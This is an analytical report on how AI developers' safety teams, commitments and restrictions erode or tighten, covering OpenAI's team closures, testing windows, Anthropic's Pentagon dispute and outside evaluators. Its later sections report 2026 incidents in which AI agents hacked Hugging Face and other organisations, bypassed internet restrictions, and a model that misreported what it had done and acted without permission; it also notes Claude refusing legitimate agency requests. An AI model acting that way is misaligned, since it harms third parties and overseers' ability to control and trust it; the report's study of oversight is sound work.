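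| July 2026 (disputed) | OpenAI reportedly splits up its Preparedness team | Senior staff in existing teams take over its subjects | It has not disbanded the team |

The AGI Readiness team advised on how prepared OpenAI and the world were for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across most kinds of work. OpenAI's alignment research did not end when the Mission Alignment team closed, although The Next Web makes it sound that way by describing the team as Superalignment's successor. OpenAI also has a team called Alignment. According to *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, a job posting for that team describes research on making models follow human intent even in high-stakes situations.

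OpenAI kept the remaining staff each time, so a headcount the next day might have shown no loss. It is harder to tell what they worked on afterwards. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned in April 2024, gave the only public estimate. He told Fortune (2024) that August that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety at OpenAI and that about 16 were left. If the company's total staff had doubled over the same period, the share working on AGI safety would have fallen to roughly a quarter of its earlier level.

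This is the recollection of one former employee and critic. It is also hard to reconcile with Kahn's figure of about 25 people in Superalignment alone that May. Many of them may have left over the summer, or Kokotajlo may have counted a narrower group. The decline he described is more credible than his numbers, since Kahn had separately counted at least six departures besides Leike's and Sutskever's.

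Mark Chen, the chief research officer, explained the July 2026 move in a memo to staff. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) quotes him as writing that OpenAI was training models at "a much faster cadence" and had "bigger coordination challenges around safety" than ever before. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems, reporting to Glaese.

Other senior people left around the same time. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) names Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who had stayed less than a year. Achiam had also left, about six months after receiving his new title.

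The dispute over the Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophes, is partly about the word "disbanded". The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) also carried the report. OpenAI then told several outlets that the team still existed. Its statement to ETV Bharat, covered in *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026), described research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain.

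In a correction to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), The Next Web admits that it should have asked OpenAI for comment first. It adds that nobody disputes that different senior people now handle different dangers. The outlet originally objected that no single team still had an overall view. OpenAI's reply partly answers this objection, because Jain has an overall view, but she is also responsible for the rest of the company's safety systems.

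OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February to run Preparedness, and he held that job for about five months. He now works on AI that improves itself, so he may be one of the three leaders in OpenAI's statement. If so, OpenAI has narrowed his job without removing him from the work.

### Is safety work stronger when many teams do it?

OpenAI said of the July 2026 move that safety work should be part of developing its most advanced models. The Next Web makes a related argument for dividing the work of Preparedness among the teams that build the systems. It says that warnings can pile up in a central team without anyone acting on them, and that the people who write the team's assessments are often not closely involved in the engineering. Many security departments have moved their specialists into product teams for the same reasons.

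The main objection is that a safety researcher inside a research group is less independent, and has less power to delay a release when the same manager decides on promotions and release dates. A long-term problem not tied to a product, such as the one Superalignment worked on, may also be neglected in favor of the group's next release.

Whether spreading the work out is a loss therefore depends on whether anyone can still stop a model. OpenAI paused training and held back GPT-6.1 Astra after the July changes, so restraint is possible under the new arrangement. But this happened in the months after a serious and very public incident, when almost any structure might have led to the same decisions. A delay in a year without such an incident, against the wishes of the product teams, would be much better evidence that someone can still stop a model.

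The change also makes it harder to measure the share of staff who work on safety. Suppose 40 engineers each spend half their time on safety. A company that wants a large figure can count all 40, while a critic can count none, because safety isn't anyone's main job. The full-time equivalent is 20, but only if the engineers still spend half their time on safety in the weeks before a launch.

### How a team shrinks without a cut

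When a company dismisses safety staff, some of them will tell reporters. A company can also shrink its safety team without dismissing anyone, by not replacing everyone who leaves. If a team of 30 loses one person a month and the company fills half of the empty posts, 24 people remain after a year and 18 after two, even if nobody decided to make the team smaller. The experienced people are often the first to go, because other employers want them most. Kokotajlo described the departures from OpenAI as "people sort of individually giving up".

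Preparedness also changed leaders repeatedly. OpenAI moved the team's first head, Aleksander Madry, to other work in July 2024. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had stepped down by April 2025, and Scandinaro took over in February 2026. The team appears to have had no permanent head for about ten months before then. A team can keep working without a leader, but it has nobody to argue for its budget. Superalignment had this problem after Sutskever stopped coming to work.

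A company can take computing power from a safety team even more easily than it can take staff. Under a quarterly budget, the team's allocation lasts about three months, and a manager who needs chips for a product can refuse the team's request without announcing it. Researchers who can't run their experiments have another reason to leave. The company might later argue that the smaller team needs fewer chips.

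OpenAI has also hired some new safety staff. But recruiting Scandinaro from Anthropic gave OpenAI one more safety employee and left Anthropic with one fewer. The Safety Fellowship OpenAI launched in April 2026 invites outside researchers to do independent work at the company. This may produce good research, but visiting researchers are unlikely to have a say in whether OpenAI releases a model.

### What the other developers have disclosed

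Figures from the other companies are sparser and come in different forms. Anthropic's clearest figure is from November 2026, when it moved more than 100 technical employees to safety work in an emergency transfer. Adding 100 people would increase a safety staff of 150 by two-thirds, but a staff of 600 by only a sixth.

Members of Google DeepMind's AGI safety and alignment team wrote in August 2024 that the team had grown by 39% the year before and by 37% so far that year. That is an increase of about 90% in twenty months (1.39 × 1.37 ≈ 1.90). These are the company's own figures for one team, and they don't show whether the team's share of all staff rose or fell.

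Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023, four months after making the White House commitments, and moved most of its members to the group that builds generative AI products. The company said they would keep supporting responsible development across Meta. The team had worked mainly on problems such as bias, so its breakup is only weak evidence about work on catastrophic risk.

There is even less public evidence about xAI. A former employee told The Verge in February 2026 that the company's safety organisation was effectively dead. One person's complaint can't establish how many people worked in that organisation, but xAI's lateness in producing a safety framework is consistent with a company that gave safety little attention.

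The evidence is too uneven to rank the five companies. OpenAI looks worst on team closures partly because it had created many named teams and partly because its former employees talk to reporters. A developer that never set up a separate safety team would have no closures to report.

### How long testers get

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to test its newest models, down from months. Its sources said testers had six months for GPT-4, while some had less than a week for o3, which was close to release. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly through automation. Heidecke, who was still in charge of safety systems, said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

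Automation is a valid defence of shorter testing, since a computer can run in an afternoon what once took a team a week. But it helps much more with running existing tests than with finding dangers nobody has thought of. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers found some of its dangerous abilities only two months into the work. If that is right, a week of automated tests could miss similar abilities in a newer model.

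Later evidence more often shows whether testing time rose or fell than how many days testers had. In his July 2026 memo, Chen wrote that release cycles had "come down greatly", which suggests that testers were still under pressure fifteen months later. By November OpenAI was reversing this trend, and it now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use and another before it is released to outsiders.

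Those earlier reviews matter because a model can cause harm before its public launch. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on unreleased models inside OpenAI's research environment. A company could give testers three months before every launch and still let its own staff use the model, or let the model use the internet, throughout that time.

OpenAI announced in November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that four outside organisations would examine its work from within. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that one of them, Apollo Research, will place six people at OpenAI for four months. That is 24 person-months, far more than a few days with a finished model. But Apollo will study how OpenAI trains its models and uses them internally, so its four months aren't directly comparable to the testing window for a single release. If OpenAI releases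 a major model every two months, it will release two during Apollo's assessment.

Access also determines what testers can do with their time, and they may learn more from a month with the training records than from a year of querying the finished product. Apollo will see unreleased models, some training data and records of suspicious behaviour, and it can talk to researchers. thezvi welcomes the arrangement but argues it falls short of the employee-level access that Altman promised in September.

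### Would a minimum help?

None of the five companies appears to have promised to keep a minimum number or share of its staff on safety. Williams and Freund proposed such a minimum to Anthropic and thought commitments of this kind would be relatively cheap, which is probably true for a modest number of staff. OpenAI's treatment of Superalignment suggests that a fixed share of computing power would be harder to guarantee for a company that is short of chips.

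The promise would need more careful wording than OpenAI used in 2023. A usable version might be that at least 8% of technical employees, averaged over each quarter, will work mainly on safety, and that an outside auditor will count them. A company with 2,000 technical employees would then need 160 people working mainly on safety. If its technical staff doubled, it would need 320, whereas a fixed promise of 160 people would amount to only 4% of the larger staff.

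The company could still meet the figure by labeling more of its work as safety. A broad definition would include engineers who stop a chatbot from being rude, which is useful work but no substitute for testing whether a model can help build a weapon. So the promise would also have to list the kinds of work that count, and the auditor would have to ask employees what they had worked on that quarter.

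## What makes commitments and safety teams hard to cut

A developer that promised a minimum number of safety staff could later withdraw that promise too. Whether it does depends partly on how much withdrawing would hurt the developer, which is W in the earlier illustration. Nobody has measured W directly, but company insiders have described several things that raise it.

### Having to explain a change

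When Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, it published a report on why it thought they met the standard. Karnofsky, who worked on the report, says the report still affects decisions. When staff consider exempting a customer from the filters or changing how the filters work, someone often points out that they will have to explain the change in the next update. So an engineer who wants to loosen a filter needs a reason that will look respectable when published. This burden is small, but it applies even to decisions too minor to reach the board.

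Version 3.4 of the policy puts similar pressure on Anthropic to keep the safeguards it describes in a Risk Report. The company must either follow the practices it has described or track noteworthy departures and report them, usually in the next Risk Report.

Having to explain a change publicly is a weak restraint when a good explanation is easy to write. Anthropic had a plausible reason for excluding more insiders from its security standard, so having to publish that reason was no obstacle. A company that must defend every safeguard it describes also has a reason to describe fewer. Karnofsky gives no example of staff abandoning a change because they would have had to explain it.

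### Officers, routines and boards

Anyone at Anthropic who wants to drop a safeguard has to convince the Responsible Scaling Officer, whose job includes asking about it. The officer approves decisions about developing and deploying models, checks major contracts against the policy and oversees whether the work has enough resources. Karnofsky says the officer also meets regularly with people from many departments.

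Daily routines also make a safety measure harder to remove. Anthropic's jailbreak filters depend on several departments, and removing the filters would change the work of each one. The pause commitment had no such routines, so the company could remove it by editing a document. That may be one reason the filters outlasted the commitment.

The people who know a policy best are well placed to defend or replace it. The officer and the chief executive are also the people who propose amendments, so the officer isn't always an obstacle to change. Karnofsky reported to the officer as an adviser while leading the rewrite.

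Requiring board approval makes a commitment harder to withdraw, because management has to persuade people who aren't responsible for meeting launch dates. Anthropic's board also receives quarterly updates on suspected violations of the policy, including those an investigation did not confirm. But the approval requirement didn't prevent Anthropic from adopting version 3.0 of the policy.

OpenAI's board used its strongest power in November 2023 when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but it could not make the decision last. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, and Altman returned within days.

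### Employees who can object, publish or leave

Employees can do more than a board can to make safety commitments hard to drop, because staff are expensive to replace, know what the company promised and can talk to reporters. They don't always use this power to promote caution, as OpenAI employees showed in 2023 when they signed a letter calling for Sam Altman's return as CEO.

Google's employees obtained a safety commitment by protesting. In April 2018 thousands of them signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. In June Google said it would not renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

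Protest at Google was less effective in 2024 and 2025 than it had been in 2018. In April 2024 Google dismissed about 50 employees after sit-ins over a cloud computing contract with the Israeli government. When the company dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons in February 2025, no protest on the scale of the one in 2018 stopped it. The dismissals may have discouraged employees from protesting, or the strongest objectors may already have left.

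An employee who resigns deprives the company of their work and may attract attention, but can no longer object from inside. Resigning is also less of a threat when former employees can't speak freely. OpenAI used to ask departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. It abandoned the practice in May 2024 after press reports exposed it.

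Anthropic has promised that its agreements won't stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns, and that staff may disclose any non-disparagement clause they sign. Its anonymous reporting channel must offer more than one recipient, including at least one board member if the report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer. These rules make it less risky for employees to object, but they help only if employees can see that something is wrong, so it matters how many of them receive the full Risk Report.

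### Customers, recruits and the first company to cut

A developer that weakens its safeguards may lose customers who want a careful supplier and recruits who want a careful employer. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, acknowledged that the company's policy played some role in its recruitment. But customers can also give a developer reason to weaken its safeguards. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, used the ordinary commercial version of Claude in 2025. The model refused some of the agency's requests, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to fix the problem. A customer with legitimate work notices a safeguard mainly when it interferes with that work, and may prefer a supplier with fewer safeguards.

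Norms deter companies from being the first to break a type of promise, but a norm lasts only until one company has an unusually strong reason to break it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that public criticism would do 20 units of harm to the first company to withdraw, 8 to the second and 3 to the third. A company that expects to lose 10 units by keeping the promise will keep it while everyone else does. If another company expects to lose 25 by keeping it and withdraws, the company facing a loss of 10 would lose only 8 by following, so it withdraws too.

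A norm also works only if people notice the cut, which is less likely if the company removes a rule in small steps or as part of a general cleanup of its policies.

### Why costs are slow to fall

Ordinary business habits can protect a safety team even if nobody is watching. Accountants call a cost "sticky" if it rises more when sales grow than it falls when sales shrink by the same amount. Anderson, Banker and Janakiraman (2003), in *Are Selling, General, and Administrative Costs “Sticky”?*, looked for this pattern in selling, general and administrative costs, using data on 7,629 firms from 1979 to 1998. They estimated this equation:

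log(costs this year ÷ costs last year) = β₀ + β₁ × log(sales this year ÷ sales last year) + β₂ × D × log(sales this year ÷ sales last year) + error

D is 1 in years when sales fell and 0 otherwise, so β₂ applies only in those years. The estimates were 0.5459 for β₁ and −0.1914 for β₂. Costs rise by about 0.55% when sales rise by 1%. When sales fall by 1%, costs fall by about 0.35%, because the two coefficients add up to 0.3545. These percentages match those in the paper's summary.

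Those percentages leave out β₀. It was 0.0481, which means costs tended to grow by about 5% a year even when sales were flat, presumably in part because of inflation. With β₀ included, the equation predicts a fall in costs only if sales fall by more than about 13% in a year.

The researchers attribute stickiness to adjustment costs. A firm that dismisses people pays severance, lowers morale and may have to recruit and train replacements if business recovers. Managers may also want to avoid the distress of dismissing colleagues they know. Consistent with this, costs were stickier at firms with more employees per dollar of sales.

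A safety team is mostly people, so the same reasons should make its headcount slow to fall. They protect its computing power much less, because a manager can reassign chips to another team without paying severance. They also don't prevent a team from shrinking when people leave and the company doesn't replace them.

Even the protection for headcount is mostly temporary. Anderson and colleagues found that more than half of the stickiness reversed the following year. When they compared four-year periods instead of single years, β₂, their measure of stickiness, shrank to −0.0343, which they could barely distinguish from zero.

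Stickiness has no effect in a fast-growing company whose sales never fall, because D is always 0. But costs still grow more slowly than sales, because β₁ is below 1. Suppose a company has 100 safety employees out of 1,000, and its sales double every year for three years. If the other 900 jobs grow in line with sales, they become 7,200. If safety staff grow as administrative costs did in the study, they increase about 3.1 times (8^0.5459), to 311. Safety staff then make up about 4% of employees, down from 10%, even though the company hasn't dismissed any of them.

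If sales then drop by a tenth, safety staff fall by under 4%, to about 300, while the rest of the company shrinks by 10%. Stickiness now helps the share recover, but only to 4.4%.

The figure in the example comes from a study of general overheads at many kinds of firm, not research teams at AI companies. *Additional Evidence on the Sticky Behavior of Costs* (2016) also notes that studies of single industries have found little or no stickiness. It is reasonable to guess that safety headcounts are sticky, but nobody appears to have tested this.

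### Anthropic's refusal to the Pentagon

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all had limits on military use and came under pressure to loosen them, which makes a rare comparison possible. Anthropic's case is the best documented because it went to court.

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, these limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and couldn't see directly how the Pentagon used the model.

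In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth threatened either to label it a supply chain risk, cutting it off from defence work, or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was a danger and the second that it was essential.

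Amodei refused on 26 February. He said the Pentagon's latest contract language had made "virtually no progress" on the two uses (Fortune, 2026). Common Dreams reported that a Pentagon spokesman had said the Pentagon would not let any company dictate how it makes operational decisions, and that several Anthropic employees praised Amodei's stand.

President Trump imposed the first penalty just over an hour before the deadline, ordering every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that defence contractors could not do business with the company, even on unrelated work. In early March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws. Anthropic told the courts that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United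 States Department of War*. Anthropic was seeking emergency relief, which gave it a reason to estimate high, but even the low end would be a substantial loss to risk over two clauses.

The Pentagon had used two laws, so Anthropic brought two cases in different courts, and their early rulings differed. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 26 March, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. On 8 April, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case.

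In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. She noted that the government no longer claimed Anthropic had a back door into deployed systems, and that it had kept negotiating a contract after the designation. She also accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

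The Washington court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September. The majority didn't dispute Anthropic's good intentions or Lin's conclusions, which concerned a different law. It held that the designation depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic had acknowledged building restrictions into Claude, and the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would add more. In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote that the law doesn't cover "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

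The Pentagon may therefore continue to remove Claude and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department, although the ruling doesn't stop the rest of the government from using it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that the government had to win only one of the two cases to create legal risk for contractors that rely on Claude.

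On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

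If the September ruling stands, it will make limits on use more expensive for any company that sells to the Pentagon. It may also discourage companies from being open about such limits, since Anthropic's openness about its own became evidence against it.

### Objections from both sides

Supporters of the Pentagon think Anthropic asked for too much. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier creates uncertainty in military operations if it keeps control over lawful uses of a system the armed forces depend on. In this view, the government should decide what is lawful and then be able to rely on the tool. Anthropic answers that existing law doesn't settle whether a use is safe, particularly when the technology is new.

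Other critics object to Anthropic doing military work at all. In November 2024 it agreed to supply Claude to US intelligence and defence agencies through Palantir, a data analysis company. Timnit Gebru, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, sarcastically contrasted the deal with Anthropic's talk of existential risk. During the dispute, Amodei (2026) stressed in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Anthropic had been the first frontier developer on the government's classified networks. The company later said it was "very proud" of supporting soldiers with tasks such as operational planning and cyber operations.

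The two limits are also narrower than they may sound. The surveillance limit protects only Americans. Anthropic defended the limit on autonomous warfare mainly by arguing that Claude can't yet do the job reliably, an argument that will weaken as models improve. Anthropic would also have had to trust the Pentagon to keep even a signed promise, because it couldn't observe how the Pentagon used Claude.

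### How OpenAI and Google withdrew their limits

Until January 2024 OpenAI's usage policies prohibited "military and warfare" uses. That month it rewrote the policies, saying it wanted them to be clearer, and removed the phrase. It kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons or harm people. After reporters noticed the change, OpenAI said some national security work fitted its mission and gave the example of cybersecurity tools it was developing with the Pentagon's research agency. In December 2024 it announced a partnership with Anduril, a weapons manufacturer, to improve defence systems that help shoot down drones.

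Google's pledge lasted longer. Its 2018 principles said it would not build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. On 4 February 2025 the company replaced them with a version without a list of forbidden uses, which promised human oversight and respect for international law and human rights. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with shared values should work together to support national security. OpenAI had already dropped its ban and Anthropic already had its agreement with Palantir, so Google was not the first to make such a move.

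### What distinguished the three cases

| | Anthropic, 2026 | Google, 2025 | OpenAI, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit at issue | Lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans | Weapons and some surveillance | All military and warfare uses |
| Where it stood | In the terms agreed for Pentagon work | In its own principles | In its own usage policies |
| Known pressure | A public ultimatum with penalties | No known ultimatum | No known ultimatum |
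| Leaders' public position | Defended the limits for weeks beforehand | Favoured more cooperation with democratic governments | Said that some military work fitted its mission |
| Outcome | Kept both limits after giving up most others | Removed the list | Removed the general ban but kept the one on weapons |

Anthropic's limits on military work were narrow and it had already agreed to the rest, so keeping them ruled out much less business than a ban on all military work would have. If the Pentagon had not retaliated against the whole company, Anthropic could have afforded to keep them fairly easily.

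The publicity probably mattered too. In January Amodei had published an essay calling for "bright red lines" on these subjects, and he discussed them with the New York Times in February. By the day of the deadline, he could not have given in unnoticed. A public ultimatum can therefore make both giving in and refusing harder. OpenAI and Google, by contrast, could choose when to make their changes and present them as improvements.

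Employee pressure doesn't clearly distinguish the commitments that lasted from those that were dropped. Some of Anthropic's staff supported its refusal, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case. But Google dropped its pledge even though its employees had once been the most effective at opposing military work.

Anthropic's character doesn't fully explain its refusal either, because the company published version 3.0 of its safety policy, without the pause commitment, on the day Amodei met Hegseth. It defended that change by arguing that one company achieves little by holding back while its rivals go ahead. The same argument would have supported giving in to the Pentagon, since Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. But Amodei said he could not "in good conscience" agree, a reason that doesn't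 depend on what rivals do. Refusing may also have been easier than pausing, because it mainly affected government business, while a long pause would have threatened all of the company's business.

Any of these explanations could be right, but three cases are too few to show which. If each company is equally likely to have or lack a given feature, that feature has a one in four chance of setting Anthropic apart from the other two (2 of the 8 possible patterns). Someone who checks ten unrelated features has a 94% chance of finding at least one that does (1 − 0.75^10).

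These cases are also only the ones that became public, so they leave out any company that quietly turned down a military contract or quietly accepted one against its own rules. Anthropic's refusal is still recent, while Google's pledge lasted more than six years before the company removed it.

The restrictions that Anthropic gave up in its negotiations with the Pentagon would make a better comparison for the two it kept. The company, customer and months were the same, so fewer other differences could explain why it kept those two. Outsiders would need a full list of what Anthropic gave up, and its reasons for each concession, to make this comparison.

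## How incidents tighten commitments, and whether the tightening lasts

Officers, routines and publicity can protect a company's existing safety measures, but they don't explain why it adopts new ones. In the second half of 2026, many new measures followed incidents in which AI models broke into other organisations' systems. On a hopeful view, each such incident raises demand for safety, and companies respond by creating rules and posts that remain after the alarm fades.

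### Government growth and NASA's safety staff

The economic historian Robert Higgs described a similar pattern in the growth of the US government in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). In a war or depression, people demand action, and the government responds with new agencies, taxes and powers. Afterwards the government shrinks, but not to its earlier size. The new agencies have staff and clients who want to keep them, and the public has grown used to a larger government. Even an agency that closes can leave a precedent. Congress created the War Finance Corporation in 1918 to lend to industries that the war effort needed, and in 1932 used it as the model for a new agency that lent to struggling banks.

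To measure a ratchet, one has to ask how much of the increase survives:

share kept = (level afterwards − level without the crisis) ÷ (peak − level without the crisis)

Suppose a company spends 10 units on safety before an incident, 30 at the peak of its response and 15 a year later. If spending would otherwise have stayed at 10, the company kept 25% of the increase the incident caused (5 of 20 units). If spending would have grown to 14 anyway, it kept only about 6% (1 of 16 units). The second calculation is usually fairer because AI companies grow so fast.

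After the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986, NASA at first acted much as Higgs would predict. A presidential commission found that the agency had cut safety staff at one of its main centres while shuttle flights became more frequent. In response, NASA created a headquarters safety office whose head reported directly to the agency's administrator.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which examined the loss of a second shuttle in February 2003, described how that effort weakened. Between 1993 and 2002 the shuttle programme's workforce, including contractors, fell from about 30,000 to about 17,500. In 1995 a review led by Christopher Kraft, a former flight director, called the shuttle a mature system and recommended cutting safety, reliability and quality assurance work "without reducing safety". NASA then handed much of the daily work to a contractor and did less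 direct checking itself.

Those totals cover the whole programme, so they don't show the safety staff's share. But the Board also criticised the safety organisation directly. The headquarters office still existed in 2003, yet the safety staff at NASA's centres depended on funding from the programmes they had to check. During Columbia's last flight, the safety staff were present but passive.

NASA kept its safety office for seventeen years but lost much of the capacity behind it. Judging only by the office's survival, an observer would have concluded that the tightening had lasted. Years without a fatal accident also made the extra checks look wasteful, which can happen to any safety measure that works well. AI companies may find it even harder to keep such measures because, unlike a government agency, they can lose customers to rivals with fewer safety checks.

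### The incidents of 2026

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face during a test. Nine days later, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Anthropic announced that Claude had hacked three organisations, which it discovered by reviewing 141,000 test runs. Meta reported a similar break-in by its Muse model in August. In September, after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal, Google disclosed that Gemini had hacked three companies in May. OpenAI's agents also gained unauthorised access to government websites and, during a training task, reached a public chatbot despite restrictions on internet access, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*. The evaluator Transluce described attempts on a Canadian government website that resembled the behaviour of OpenAI's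 agents, but did not confidently attribute them to the company. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* also describes a May incident involving the software distribution service RubyGems, which OpenAI did not report, and a June breach of an Australian government health portal. Several of these incidents happened before July but became public only later, so the run of disclosures partly reflects closer scrutiny by companies and reporters.

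### OpenAI pauses, resumes and pauses again

OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August. For two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning on models it was preparing to deploy. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. According to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*, the company used the time to strengthen security, run exercises in which it attacked its own systems, and extend its monitoring. Smaller training runs continued, but the company kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment, meaning that the model would behave as its developers intend.

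OpenAI said it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, and the slowdown was short. OpenAI reports in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it restarted the large run on 28 August, and it began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected customers on 3 September. It had also promised to rewrite its safety rules, which could have a longer effect than either pause.

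A week after that release, Altman told staff that OpenAI was considering slowing its most advanced systems and wanted other companies to do the same, according to Infobae's *OpenAI estudia frenar sus sistemas de inteligencia artificial más avanzados* (2026). Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said he expected voluntary pauses to become common until the industry had a shared set of safety limits. If he is right, developers will pause repeatedly, and each temporary pause will require someone to decide that the situation is serious enough.

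OpenAI paused work again within weeks. In late September, after the agent reached the public chatbot, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. Webtekno reported at the end of November that it was unclear whether the pause had ended. Some frontier training had evidently resumed by then, because OpenAI said it was now doing this training without live internet access. This is the best example of partial tightening among OpenAI's responses, because the work resumed under a stricter condition.

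On 28 September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which the training pause did not cover. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi quotes the Wall Street Journal's interview with Saachi Jain, who said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. The model also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI hopes to train future models from the same base.

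Altman called the decision part of the normal course of business, because the model wouldn't have been good for users. By his account, OpenAI was holding back a defective product, as companies did long before the summer's incidents. But a model that exceeds its permissions is both a poor product and the kind of model that caused those incidents, so it's unclear from the decision whether product quality or safety mattered more.

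### Anthropic's first steps and a letter from staff

Anthropic described its own first measures on 31 August. It had halted outside cyber evaluations, paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, and moved about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy. The transfer was large, though work on reliability may do more to keep the service running for customers than to prevent a catastrophe.

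Employees across the industry had already asked for something more lasting. In late July, more than 1,000 of them signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter that put pressure on the companies but did not bind them. According to Infobae, it called for a mechanism to moderate AI development. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thezvi describes it as a call to prepare for a possible slowdown. People could therefore sign it without agreeing that it was time to slow down, which helps explain why so many did.

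Some employees left instead. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September and accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. Singh (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* that Joe Benton, who had left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks earlier, said AI companies were "underinvesting in safety". Benton planned to work on independent evaluations, so his departure may have weakened Anthropic's safety team but strengthened outside checks.

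### Outside evaluators inside the company

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the attack on Hugging Face suggested to him what a more capable group of agents could do. He worried that within six to twelve months such a group could take over much of the internet's computing equipment and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He also thought a slowdown would achieve more now than in 2023, because current models are capable enough for researchers to learn from them how alignment fails.

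Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators at every frontier company, coordination among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first. The evaluators would have ongoing access similar to employees', check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Within hours, Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

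Anthropic's grant of access to outside evaluators comes closer to a standing rule than most of the other responses. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, describes the access as permanent, but evaluators have so far worked for fixed periods. METR was inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to *Same Song, New Ticker* in the sceptical newsletter Tech Trenches. That work began a month before Amodei's promise, so the promise doesn't explain why it started. Apollo Research has four months at OpenAI.

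METR's findings suggest that such access is useful. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before (range: 1.3 to 3 times), and that the company's own use of AI probably caused about 80% of the speed-up. Outsiders could hardly have estimated this from released models alone. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers of the public report have to rely on METR's judgment.

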